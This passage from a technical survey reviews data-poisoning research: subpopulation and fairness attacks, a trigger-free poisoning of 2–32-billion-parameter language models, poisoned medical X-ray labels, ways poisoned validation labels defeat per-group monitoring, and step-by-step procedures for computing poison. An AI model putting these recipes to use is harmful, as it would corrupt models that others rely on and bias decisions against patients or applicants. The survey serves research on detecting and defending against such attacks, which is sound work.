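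In the loan example, this recipe would add 100 records and produce a tie. The attacker needs only 81 because ten of the town's labels were already negative.

The attack needs fewer poisoned examples when the subgroups differ in size. If the smallest subgroup has a share γ of the population, fewer than 2γn poisoned examples are enough with high probability. For n = 1,000 examples in five subgroups, the smallest with a 1% share, the general limit is 200 poisoned examples, but 20 would almost certainly be enough.

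Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, extended the result from the smallest subgroup to all of them. If a learner decides purely by subgroup, an attacker can reverse its answer for any subgroup by flipping more than half of that subgroup's labels. The number of flips needed is proportional to the subgroup's size, so small subgroups should be the easiest to attack.

It is less certain how well the assumptions describe real models. Jagielski and colleagues cite Vitaly Feldman, who showed that nearest-neighbour classifiers and some linear models with very many parameters are locally dependent, and suggested that neural networks are too. Their experiments support the assumptions only in part. A majority learner should mostly keep its answers at α = 0.5, where correct labels still outnumber wrong ones by two to one, and fail completely at α = 2. The real models already made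 many more errors at α = 0.5, yet no subgroup fell to 0% accuracy even at α = 2.

The paper gives two ways round the theorem. First, a particular combination of model and data may not lead to subgroup-wide decisions. Second, the theorem covers only defences without human input, so people could use a varied and carefully annotated validation set to detect an attack. In the loan example, a few dozen verified repayments from the town would be enough to expose the false rule. But someone would first have to think of checking that town, and a ClusterMatch subgroup may not correspond to any category that would occur to an annotator.

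Some training methods are designed to help underrepresented groups by giving extra weight to examples that a first model misclassifies, or to examples in the smallest cluster. Poisoned examples often have the same properties, so these methods can amplify an attack on the groups they are meant to help. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) reports that such methods often identified between 98.2% and 100% of the poison as belonging to a minority group.

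### What makes a subgroup vulnerable

#### Separability in linear models

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) studied linear support vector machines. For each subgroup, they looked for the smallest number of added examples that made the model misclassify half of the subgroup's members. They defined the difficulty of the attack as this number divided by the size of the clean training set. The attacker could choose the content of the poisoned examples as well as their labels, which makes these attacks stronger than label flipping.

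The attacks targeted 12,317 subgroups in artificial datasets and 2,736 in UCI Adult. Another 1,602 subgroups in UCI Adult needed no attack, because the clean model already misclassified at least half of their members.

In artificial datasets whose two classes overlapped, almost every subgroup was easy to attack. In one such dataset, the hardest subgroup illustrated required poison equal to 3.5% of the training set. When the classes were well separated, the choice of subgroup mattered much more. In one dataset, the poison required ranged from just over 5% to just under 36% of the training set.

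Rose and colleagues looked for the model with the lowest loss on the clean training data among those that misclassify at least half of a subgroup. The difference between its loss and the clean model's predicted how hard the subgroup was to poison. The subgroup's size did not predict this in either the artificial data or UCI Adult, and neither did the clean model's accuracy or loss on its members. If the difference in loss is small, the boundary can move past the subgroup while almost all other examples stay on the correct side. If correctly labelled examples surround the subgroup, moving the boundary misclassifies many of them too, and the attacker has to add enough poison to outweigh them.

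A subgroup's description is a poor predictor of how hard the subgroup is to poison. Two groups of women in clerical jobs in UCI Adult differed only in whether the census recorded them as "unmarried" or "not in family". The groups were of similar size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. Yet the difficulty was 2% for the first (roughly 300 added examples) and 7% for the second (roughly 1,100). Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, those with more high earners among people of the same description tended to be easier targets, but difficulty varied widely even among groups that were alike in this respect.

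Attacks on linear models can also require a very large number of poisoned examples. Suya and colleagues attacked three UCI Adult clusters that the clean models classified perfectly, aiming to make the poisoned models misclassify every member. To bring accuracy in a cluster close to zero, they had to add between 1,630 and 2,428 examples to a training set of 15,682, even though they knew the whole training set and could choose any content and label. They also calculated that, for support vector machines, no attacker could produce nearly the same poisoned models with many fewer examples. For one cluster, the attack used 1,866 examples and the theoretical minimum was 1,667. An attack with fewer examples might still exist if it produced a different model that also failed on the cluster.

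These budgets are 10% to 15% of the training set, while budgets of about 1% or less heavily damaged the neural networks in the table above at α = 1. The goals differ, since none of those networks lost all accuracy on a subgroup, but the shape of the decision boundary probably explains much of the difference in budgets. A large network can bend its boundary around a small region, but moving a straight boundary for one subgroup also moves it for others.

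#### Model size

Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of model size directly in 1,626 poisoning experiments. They used UCI Adult, CivilComments (online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not) and CelebA (celebrity photographs that it classifies by gender). On each dataset, they compared smaller and larger models of similar design. They used annotations to define all the subgroups, as in FeatureMatch.

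Larger models generally suffered more. The table shows how much higher the target damage was for the largest model than for the smallest, as a percentage of the smallest model's damage:

| Dataset | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | 0% | 22% |

Gupta and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with artificial two-dimensional data. When they poisoned one cluster, the simplest model's decision boundary hardly moved, because correctly labelled clusters nearby held it in place. The boundary of a network with two layers and 300 nodes bent to fit the poisoned cluster.

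Model size mattered most for medium-sized subgroups. For one of these, 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, the target damage at α = 2 was 2 points for BERT Tiny, the smallest language model tested, and 82 points for the larger BERT Medium. For the largest subgroups, such as the 31,282 non-toxic comments that mention women, model size made almost no difference at α = 2. An attack on a group that large supplies so many wrong labels that even a small model learns them.

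Poisoning may also do more damage when the input clearly shows which subgroup an example belongs to. For subgroups that made up about 3% of the training set, the damage to the largest model reached about 80 points on UCI Adult, 35 on CivilComments and 25 on CelebA. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because the census records list race, sex and education, and a few specific words identify the subject of a comment, whereas a model has to infer age or hair colour from a photograph.

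#### Why very small subgroups can resist

The attacks did very little damage to the smallest subgroups in these experiments, averaging 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA, whatever the model. This seems to contradict the theorem, under which small subgroups are the easiest to attack.

This is partly because the theorem concerns the number of poisoned examples, whereas Gupta and colleagues kept the poisoning rate constant across subgroups. At α = 2, their attack flipped about 150 labels in the smallest CelebA subgroup, which had 226 members, and about 40,000 in the largest. The experiment therefore does not show how subgroups compare when the same number of examples is poisoned in each.

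That cannot be the whole explanation, because two thirds of the labels in the small subgroup were wrong, and a learner that followed the local majority would have failed there too. The subgroup consisted of slim, older, pale-skinned people with blond hair and no beard, and the model evidently did not treat it as a unit. A network can recognise the gender of such a person from features it learned from many thousands of other faces, and 150 wrong labels do not outweigh those features.

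Even a small subgroup can be vulnerable if the model treats it as a unit. ClusterMatch selects such subgroups, which is why adding 29 images could do so much damage on UTKFace. The same explanation fits the lack of a relationship between subgroup size and vulnerability in linear models, where how hard the attack is depends on how strongly the surrounding examples hold the decision boundary in place. In all three sets of experiments, a subgroup is vulnerable if the model can change its predictions there without changing them elsewhere, and a larger model can do this for more subgroups.

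The papers also apply α differently, which affects any comparison between them. For a subgroup of 100 examples, α = 2 means the following:

| Method | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues add examples | 100 | 200 |
| Gupta and colleagues flip labels in place | 33 | 67 |

Both methods produce the same ratio of wrong to correct labels, so a learner that followed the local majority would respond identically to them. But the first method puts three times as many wrong examples into the training set, which matters for a model that also learns from outside the subgroup. The small CelebA and CivilComments groups may therefore have resisted partly because the attack was weaker at the same nominal rate. Flipping labels in place also requires different access, because the attacker must alter data that the victim already holds.

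Vulnerability varies just as much between single inputs. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) describes 900 targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 images of planes, each meant to make the model assign one image to a particular wrong class. About 59% of the attacks succeeded every time, while 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. An average success rate hides this variation, as an average over subgroups does.

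### Tests on recent models

The image and text classifiers in these experiments are small by current standards. Recent work has mostly tried new attack methods on similar networks. For example, in *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) rewrote labels in memory during training and redirected chosen image clusters to a wrong class with 96% to 100% success.

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested current language models more directly in *PoisonForge*. They poisoned one task, such as writing a poem from a title, in 12 openly available models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The task took the place of a subgroup, and the attack needed no trigger. Ten poisoned examples, added to 1,000 clean ones from other tasks, taught the model to work a chosen item, such as the name of a country, into its poems.

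With the settings that worked best on each model, the item appeared in more than 70% of poems for 11 of the 12 models. The average over all settings was 38.8%. On other tasks, the item appeared in about 0.5% of outputs, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point.

This shows that narrow poisoning without a trigger can work on much larger models, but it differs from a subpopulation attack in two respects. The poison inserted unwanted content instead of causing wrong answers. The clean training data also contained no examples of the poisoned task, so there were no correct examples to counteract the ten false ones, as there were in the attacks on image and text classifiers.

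Sun and colleagues found no significant link between model size and the attack's success, in contrast to the results for classifiers. The training method mattered far more. The attack succeeded in 43.1% of cases on average with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, but in 4.7% when the developer retrained all the weights. Sun and colleagues think full retraining dilutes the poison's influence, but they also used a learning rate ten times lower for it, which could account for some of the difference. On UTKFace and IMDB, by contrast, retraining the whole network had made the attack more damaging.

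## Poisoning aimed at demographic groups and fairness measures

A subpopulation attack can target any set of similar inputs. When that set is a group defined by sex, age or race, the errors also amount to discrimination, which may be some attackers' main goal. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, suggest that an attacker might make a government agency's model look unfair to discredit the agency, or skew credit decisions for profit.

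### Two measures of disparity

Let Ŷ = 1 stand for a favourable decision, Y for the true outcome and S for the group, coded 1 or 0. The statistical parity difference compares how often the model favours each group:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0)|

The equalized odds difference compares people who have the same true outcome. It takes the gap among those with Y = 1 and the gap among those with Y = 0, and keeps the larger:

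max over y of |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0)|

Both run from 0 (no disparity) to 1. Suppose a bank's model decides on 100 men and 100 women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 50 |
| Would repay, and approved | 45 | 30 |
| Would default | 50 | 50 |
| Would default, but approved | 15 | 10 |

The model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, so the statistical parity difference is 0.20. Among people who would repay, it approves 90% of men and 60% of women. Among those who would default, it approves 30% of men and 20% of women. The equalized odds difference is the larger of these two gaps, 0.30. Some papers use only the gap among people with Y = 1, called the equal opportunity difference, and also abbreviate it as EOD.

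Raising a disparity is a different goal from raising one group's error. If the model rejected ten more women who would repay and approved ten more who would default, its error rate for women would rise from 30% to 50%, but the statistical parity difference would stay at 0.20. If it instead approved every man, nothing would change for women, but the two measures would rise to 0.60 and 0.80. A disparity can also grow while the model becomes more accurate. Approving the five remaining men who would repay would remove five errors but raise the measures to 0.25 and 0.40.

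Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, found that poison designed to lower accuracy changed disparities much less than poison designed to raise them. Mehrabi and colleagues reached the same conclusion on three datasets.

### Missed pneumonia in one group of patients

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) attacked a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 26,684 images from a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) competition and trained on five splits, each with about 18,500 images for training, 2,700 for validation and 5,520 for testing.

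In each experiment they chose one group of patients and relabelled a share r of its pneumonia cases as "no finding". They tried r = 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on 17 groups: two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age. They flipped labels in the training and validation sets but left the test labels correct. They also tested the models on two external datasets, CheXpert (191,023 images) and MIMIC (230,711).

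The main measure was the miss rate, the share of pneumonia patients whom the model classifies as healthy. To compare groups, Kulkarni and colleagues defined a vulnerability score ν, which measures how fast the gap between a group's miss rate and the overall miss rate grows as r rises. A positive score means the attacked group's miss rate rose faster than the overall rate.

| Group attacked | RSNA | CheXpert | MIMIC |
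|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Male | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Under 20 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| 20 to 40 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| 60 to 80 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

The bias mostly carried over to the outside collections, except for the youngest group, because neither collection includes children. Two other network designs also ranked patients under 20 as the most vulnerable age group and those aged 40 to 60 as the least. But they did not agree that female patients are more vulnerable than male patients, so that finding may be specific to one design.

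The score is not a count of missed patients. Patients over 80 scored only 0.89 despite a large gap in miss rates. The study sets this group aside because the test set had just 50 images from it.

The damage spread to similar patients. Attacking those aged 60 to 80 also hurt those aged 40 to 60 (ν = 1.74), and attacking males under 20 hurt females of the same age (2.45). When the attack targeted females under 20, their score was −0.18, while the score for males under 20 was 1.99. The test set had only 137 images of females under 20, so chance could explain part of this odd result.

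Kulkarni and colleagues call an attack undetectable if it lowers the model's performance on the targeted group but not its overall performance. They tested this with significance tests on the overall figures and did not run any method for detecting poisoned data. The claim that the attack is undetectable is plausible for patients under 20, who supplied 6% of the training images. It is weaker for female patients, who make up 41% of the test set, because a large rise in their miss rate must also affect the overall rate, and five training runs may be too few to show the change.

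They also describe a subtler way to hide an attack. Patients under 20 started with a lower miss rate than average. Their rate was still 4 percentage points below the overall rate when half of their pneumonia labels were flipped, but 5 points above it when three quarters were. At some fraction between those two, the rates are equal, and a developer who only compares the group with the average would see nothing wrong. The threshold shift from one-sided flips would be expected to produce this late change.

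### The Proportional Fairness Attack

The X-ray attack raises one group's errors, whereas *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) targets the disparity between groups. It starts from the most unfair model possible, which gives every member of the advantaged group (S = 1) a favourable decision and everyone else an unfavourable one, regardless of their other features. Both fairness measures equal 1 for this model.

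Their Proportional Fairness Attack adds examples that push a model towards this behaviour. The attacker holds the training data and proceeds in rounds:

1. Train a surrogate model on the clean data plus the poison so far.
2. Choose which group the next batch of poison will come from.
3. Find members of that group whom the surrogate treats "wrongly" from the attacker's point of view: advantaged people it rejects, or disadvantaged people it approves.
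4. Copy their records, label the advantaged ones favourable and the disadvantaged ones unfavourable, and add the copies to the training set.

If the attacker finds nobody in step 3, they make up records with random features. The attacker produces 100 candidate sets this way and keeps the one with the best balance of disparity and accuracy on held-out data.

For step 2, Chan and Tong compute a margin for each group, P(S = s, Y = 1) − P(S = s, Y = 0), and pick the group whose extra examples would drive the two margins furthest apart. As written, this rule always produces a tie, because adding a favourable example to the advantaged group raises its margin by exactly as much as adding an unfavourable one to the other group lowers that group's margin. The choice can matter only if the calculation also uses the surrogate's predictions, which do not appear in the formula.

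The theory behind the attack concerns naive Bayes, a simple classifier that multiplies separate probabilities for each feature. For a person with features x₁, x₂ and so on, it picks the label y with the highest value of

P(Y = y) × P(S = s | Y = y) × P(x₁ | Y = y) × P(x₂ | Y = y) × …

Chan and Tong prove that, with enough poison, group membership alone determines the outcome. They balance the two labels so that the first factor favours neither. They choose the other features so that these become unrelated to the label, and those factors cancel too. Each poisoned example also ties the group more closely to its label, so the ratio between the two values of the second factor grows without limit. The theorem assumes that the attacker can add unlimited poisoned examples and does not give a number that would suffice.

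Their main comparison also used a very large budget, with as many poisoned examples as clean ones. They tested four kinds of model on German credit records, a survey of drug use, and COMPAS, a set of Florida defendants' records used to predict reoffending. Sex was the sensitive attribute throughout. The table shows the changes on COMPAS next to those from the strongest version of the older random anchoring attack.

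| Model | Accuracy, new attack | Equalized odds difference, new attack | Accuracy, anchoring | Equalized odds difference, anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −41.9 points | +0.775 | −6.5 points | +0.373 |
| Logistic regression | −28.1 points | +0.770 | −13.4 points | +0.665 |
| Decision tree | −30.6 points | +0.775 | −1.7 points | −0.036 |
| Nearest neighbours | −4.4 points | +0.159 | −5.5 points | +0.053 |

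The new attack created much more disparity, especially in decision trees, where the older one failed. In four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the equalized odds difference reached its maximum of 1. But accuracy fell by 4 to 42 points, which does not fit the paper's description of a small fraction of poison and an accuracy loss "comparable or only slightly worse" than that of earlier attacks. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the new attack produced 0.105 more disparity than anchoring but lowered accuracy by another 15 points.

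Much of this loss of accuracy follows from the goal of maximum disparity. Given the shares of outcomes in the COMPAS data, a model that decided by sex alone would be right about 51% of the time, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to stop well short of that goal. Chan and Tong did not test the attack with a surrogate of a different type from the victim's model, or against victim models trained to be fair.

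### Earlier attacks on fairness

Solans and colleagues calculated how each poisoned record would change the trained model, then adjusted the record to push disadvantaged people towards unfavourable decisions and advantaged people towards favourable ones. When the attacker knew the model, this raised disparities on COMPAS with a modest loss of accuracy. When the attacker used a surrogate model instead, the results became erratic and accuracy fell sharply once poison exceeded about 20%. Poison computed for logistic regression worked well against support vector machines and naive Bayes, but less well against decision trees and random forests.

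Mehrabi and colleagues proposed a similar calculated attack, which was the most effective in their comparison, and a simpler one called anchoring. In anchoring, the attacker picks a real person and surrounds them with poisoned examples from the same group but with the opposite label. This requires no calculation, so it is faster and does not depend on the type of model, but the attacker has less control over how much accuracy is lost.

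In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used poisoning mainly to lower the accuracy of models trained to satisfy a limit on the equalized odds difference. Such a limit gives a small group as much influence as a large one, so a few poisoned examples in the smallest group can distort the whole model. On COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute, the attack placed most of its poisoned examples among Black people with the less common label.

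The attack worked even when the attacker could only choose which real, correctly labelled records to add, up to 10% of the number of clean ones. For a model limited to a disparity of 0.01 on its training data, the attack raised the disparity on clean test data from 0.06 to 0.37. A model with no fairness limit reached 0.26 under a comparable attack. Chang and colleagues had first removed the hardest cases from the clean data, so the size of the effect may differ on the original records.

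### Biased participants in federated learning

In federated learning, a malicious client can attack fairness without touching its data. Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, had it minimise

ordinary loss − λ × disparity

The first term keeps the client's model accurate, the second rewards unfairness, and λ sets the balance between them. An earlier attack, EAB-FL, instead hides the bias in parts of the network that contribute little to its predictions.

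The next table gives the statistical parity difference of the shared model on UCI Adult under five rules for combining updates. The median rule takes the middle value of each model parameter to limit the influence of outliers. FairFed gives more weight to clients whose fairness score is close to the global one. With FairTrade, each client trains under a fairness limit, and the system searches for a good balance between fairness and accuracy.

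| Rule | No attack | One malicious client | Two malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.498 |
| Krum (keeps the most typical update) | 0.267 | 0.383 | 0.389 |
| Median | 0.387 | 0.408 | 0.425 |
| FairFed | 0.368 | 0.442 | 0.498 |
| FairTrade | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.084 |

Accuracy never dropped by more than about one point, so a check on accuracy would have missed the attack. FairFed did no better than plain averaging. Disparity under FairTrade quadrupled with two attackers but stayed far below the disparity under the other rules.

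The attack was easier to notice when Kasyap and colleagues divided the data among clients by the sensitive attribute. Two malicious clients raised disparity under federated averaging from 0.314 to 0.986, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 50.3%.

#### The Fairis rule

Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, propose a rule designed for this threat. Each client k reports the equal opportunity difference Fₖ of its model on its own data, and the server gives it the weight

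ωₖ = (η − Fₖ) / Σⱼ (η − Fⱼ)

where η is a constant slightly above 1. In their example, three clients report 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18. With η = 1.01, the numerators are 0.16, 0.79 and 0.83, and the weights are 9%, 44% and 47%.

Trivedi and colleagues prove three properties of the rule, which they also checked with the proof assistant Lean. A client's weight falls as its reported disparity rises, if the other scores stay the same. Every client keeps some weight, so no client's patients or customers disappear from the model. A biased client cannot obtain the weight of a perfectly fair one, whereas under FairFed it can gain weight by matching the global score. If the server also caps the size of each update, the rule limits how far an attacker can move the shared model in one round.

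All of this assumes that clients report their scores honestly. The attacker in the proofs trains a biased model and reports the bias truthfully, but a real attacker could report a disparity of zero and receive the largest weight. Even honest scores can miss a disparity that appears only when the clients' data are combined. Suppose one bank has 99 men and one woman who would repay, and the model approves them all. Another bank has one man and 99 women who would repay, and the model rejects them all. Each bank reports a disparity of zero, but across both banks the model approves 99% of the men and 1% of the women.

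The tests used one attacker among three clients on three financial datasets. On Taiwanese credit records, the rule cut one attacker's weight from an equal share of 33.3% to 19.8%, although its accuracy had fallen by only half a point. On Adult, the rule gave mild attackers slightly more than an equal share, because the honest clients' models were already so unfair that the attacker did not stand out. Only the strongest attacker lost weight there, and its accuracy also fell by 20 points.

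Giving the attacker less weight did not always help the honest clients. Under the strongest attack, their average disparity was lower with Fairis than with equal weights on the Taiwanese data (0.409 against 0.542), but higher on Adult (0.510 against 0.479). Trivedi and colleagues did not compare Fairis with FairTrade, and they call this comparison the most important missing experiment.

### What per-group monitoring can catch

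Most of these attacks depend on nobody checking each group's results separately. A developer who measures error rates for each group on correctly labelled test cases can expose the X-ray attack, as Kulkarni and colleagues did. Chan and Tong expect their attack to go unnoticed only if nobody monitors the affected group.

For patients under 20, even flipping three quarters of the pneumonia labels did not significantly change a common measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, but it did significantly raise the miss rate. Monitoring should therefore track misses and false alarms separately, and compare each group with its own past results as well as with the average.

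Many medical image collections leave out patients' age, sex or race, so developers cannot compute miss rates for groups defined by the missing information. An attacker may not need these records, since networks can infer age and sex from an X-ray. Monitoring by sex alone could also miss an attack on males under 20, whose images make up 9% of the male test images.

A test set may contain too few patients from a group to reveal an attack on that group. Only patients who have the disease count towards a miss rate. If the normal rate is 20%, a developer needs about 140 such patients in the group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. The RSNA test set had 50 images of patients over 80, including healthy patients. Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. With no attack, 17 independent checks at the 5% level would produce at least one false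 alarm 58% of the time. A stricter level reduces false alarms but requires more patients.

**Poisoned validation labels.** An attacker who also flips validation labels can make the worse model look better. Suppose a validation set includes 100 children with pneumonia, and the attacker relabels 75 of them at random as healthy. A clean model that detects 80 of the 100 cases matches only 35 of the labels. A poisoned model that detects 20 matches 65, so a developer who selects models by accuracy will choose the poisoned one.

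The miss rate is harder to distort in this example. The poisoned model misses about 20 of the 25 children whose labels are still correct, which reveals the problem if 25 cases are enough for a reliable estimate. But an attacker who knows which children the model will miss can relabel exactly those children, so they no longer count as misses. If the attacker relabels all 100, no positive cases remain and the developer cannot calculate a miss rate, although a group with no recorded pneumonia should itself raise suspicion.

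Fairness constraints enforced during training have the same weakness, since the models attacked by Chang and colleagues satisfied those constraints on the poisoned data. A reliable check needs test cases from a source the attacker cannot access, with independently verified labels.

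## Computing poison to break one prediction or the whole model

Most of the attackers described so far used ready-made examples, flipping labels, copying records or mislabelling members of a subgroup. An attacker with more knowledge and computing power can instead calculate what each poisoned example should contain, down to the individual pixels of an image. The labels can then stay correct, and a single altered photograph may be enough to change a prediction.

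### Two nested problems

The attacker looks for poison D′ that makes the trained model do as badly as possible:

maximise L(V, θ̂) over D′, where θ̂ minimises L(D ∪ D′, θ)

The second part describes the victim, who adds D′ to the clean data D and trains as usual to get the weights θ̂. The first part describes the attacker, who measures that model's loss on a set of examples V. Researchers call this a bilevel, or two-level, optimisation problem, because each choice of D′ in the outer problem requires a complete training run in the inner one. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) treat it as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader (here the attacker, who plants the data) moves first and a follower (the victim, who trains on it) responds.

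The attacker sets V to a sample of all inputs for an availability attack, one subgroup for a subpopulation attack, or a single input x_t for targeted poisoning. A targeted attacker usually wants a particular wrong answer, so they minimise the loss on x_t with that answer as the label.

Limits on D′ represent the attacker's access. Some attackers can only add examples, while others can alter a few existing images by an amount too small to see. An attacker may also require that the poison pass the victim's data filter.

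The mean of a set of numbers is the simplest model to attack. It is the value θ that minimises the average of (x − θ)²/2, so computing it is a form of training. Suppose 99 clean values average 0 and an attacker adds one value of 50. The mean becomes 50/100 = 0.5. Adding 5,000 instead would move it to 50, and the attacker can set the mean to any value m by adding 100m.

If the victim rejects any value outside the range −1 to 1, one poisoned value can move the mean by at most 0.01. To reach 0.5, the attacker then needs 99 poisoned values of 1, as many as there are clean ones, whereas one poisoned value is enough when the inputs are unbounded.

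For larger models, nobody can work out the best poison so directly. The poison affects the loss on V only through the trained weights, so its effect is a product of two factors:

∂L(V, θ̂)/∂D′ = ∂L(V, θ̂)/∂θ̂ × ∂θ̂/∂D′

The first factor is an ordinary gradient. The second is how the finished weights shift when the attacker slightly changes a poisoned example, which is hard to compute because it depends on the whole of training. Attack methods differ mainly in how they deal with this difficulty.

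### Gradients through a support vector machine

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, calculated the second factor exactly for SVMs. A trained SVM gives each training example a weight a, and these weights, together with an offset b, determine the boundary. Some examples lie exactly on the edge of the margin. When the attacker moves the poisoned example a little, the weights and the offset must adjust so that those examples stay on the edge:

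Q ∂a + y ∂b = −a_c ∂Q_c, with yᵀ∂a = 0

Q contains the similarities among the margin examples, with signs that depend on their labels, and y contains the labels themselves (+1 or −1). The poisoned example has weight a_c, and ∂Q_c is the change in its similarity to the margin examples. The right-hand side is the disturbance, and the left-hand side is the adjustment that cancels it. The attack then proceeds in small steps:

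1. Copy an example from the class under attack and give it the other label.
2. Retrain the SVM with this example included.
3. Solve the equations to find the direction in which the validation loss rises fastest, and move the example a short distance that way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising.

Each round involves updating the SVM and solving one equation per margin example, plus one more equation. This takes little computation for small datasets. The steps must be short because the equations hold only while no example enters or leaves the margin.

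Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on linear SVMs trained on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. In the runs they present, one poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The label flip in step 1 did much less damage on its own. As the attack progressed, a 7 labelled as a 1 began to look more like a 1.

The lack of a bound that made the mean so fragile also affected linear SVMs. The validation loss could keep rising as the poisoned example moved further away, so Biggio and colleagues had to stop it once it was too far from the real data. Results also varied widely between random samples of training images. The attack assumed that the attacker knew the whole training set, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic, but they suggest that an attacker could use similar data instead.

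### Influence functions

Influence functions, which Jagielski and colleagues used to strengthen subpopulation attacks, began as a statistical tool for finding the data points that most affect a fitted model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to machine learning. Suppose a training example z counts slightly more than the others, by an extra weight ε. The trained weights then move at the rate

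dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how steeply the loss rises in each direction as the weights move away from their best values. An example therefore has the most influence in directions where the loss on the rest of the data rises slowly.

The approximation is close for a simple mean, whose loss has gradient θ − x and second derivative 1. If 99 values have a mean θ̂ of 0, a new value of 50 has influence 50. Adding it corresponds to ε = 1/99, so the formula gives a new mean of 50/99 ≈ 0.505, while the true mean is 50/100 = 0.5.

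To find out how a change in the pixels of z affects the loss on a target x_t, Koh and Liang differentiate once more:

−∇L(x_t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂)

The attacker changes each pixel a little in the direction that this formula indicates, retrains the model and repeats.

Computing H and its inverse directly takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n examples and p weights. With a million weights, p³ alone is 10¹⁸. Koh and Liang avoid this by computing only the products of H with vectors, which never requires writing out H itself. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient, and the total then grows in proportion to n × p. The theory assumes that training has reached the single best set of weights, which is not true of most neural networks. Even so, on a small network that was still training, the predicted and actual effects of removing an example had a correlation of 0.86.

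Koh and Liang retrained only the final layer of Inception v3, a large image network, to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. The network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They then attacked each of the 591 separately by altering training images. The changes were so small that they disappeared when the pixels were rounded to whole numbers for display.

| Training images altered, out of 1,800 | Test images whose prediction changed |
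|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | all but one |

Ambiguous images were the best ones to alter. By changing one photograph that contained both a dog and a fish, Koh and Liang made the network misclassify 16 of 30 pictures of the same dog.

These results depended on a favourable setting, because retraining only the last layer of a network is equivalent to fitting a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier to which the theory applies well. The images also moved much further in the network's representation than in their pixels, so a defender who examines the representation might detect them. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder as training sets grow.

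### Gradient matching

Poisoning is harder when the developer trains the whole network from scratch, because the attacker must design the poison before the weights it has to work on exist. Poison Frogs, a 2018 method, altered training images until a network represented them almost as it represented the target. This worked when the developer kept most of an existing network fixed, but rarely when the developer trained from scratch.

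MetaPoison, from 2020, instead simulated several training steps for each change to the poison and averaged the results over 24 models. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated that MetaPoison needs about 8,900 times as much computation as a single pass through the training data. They proposed gradient matching, which needs much less.

If the attacker could add the target to the training set with the wrong label, the network would simply learn it. The attacker cannot do that, but they can alter other images so that these push the weights in the same direction. For small changes Δᵢ to the poisoned images xᵢ, they minimise

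1 − cos( ∇L(x_t, y_wrong), Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ) )

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. The first is the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce. The second is the one that the correctly labelled poison does produce. To have an otter classified as a dog, for example, the attacker would:

1. Take a network already trained on clean data and keep its weights fixed.
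2. Select a small number of dog images from the training set.
3. Adjust their pixels over 250 steps to bring the two gradients into line, without exceeding the limit on visible changes.
4. Repeat from eight random starting points and keep the best set.

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the victim takes small enough steps, each step also lowers the attacker's loss. The attacker aligns them at only one set of weights, so success is not guaranteed. In a test with a ResNet-18 network, however, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training.

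The method is fast because it processes only the poisoned images and never simulates training. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, it took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison. The attack changed the prediction for the target in 80% of trials on ResNet-18 by altering 0.05% of the images, with no pixel changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

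Many developers randomly shift, crop and mirror images during training, and this weakened the attack. On CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget, the attack always succeeded against a victim who did not do this, but only 32.5% of the time against one who did. When the attacker simulated the same random changes while computing the poison, success rose to 91.3%.

A standard benchmark also tested whether poison computed for one type of network works on others. The table gives success rates for a 1% budget on CIFAR-10:

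| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Gradient matching, computed on one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
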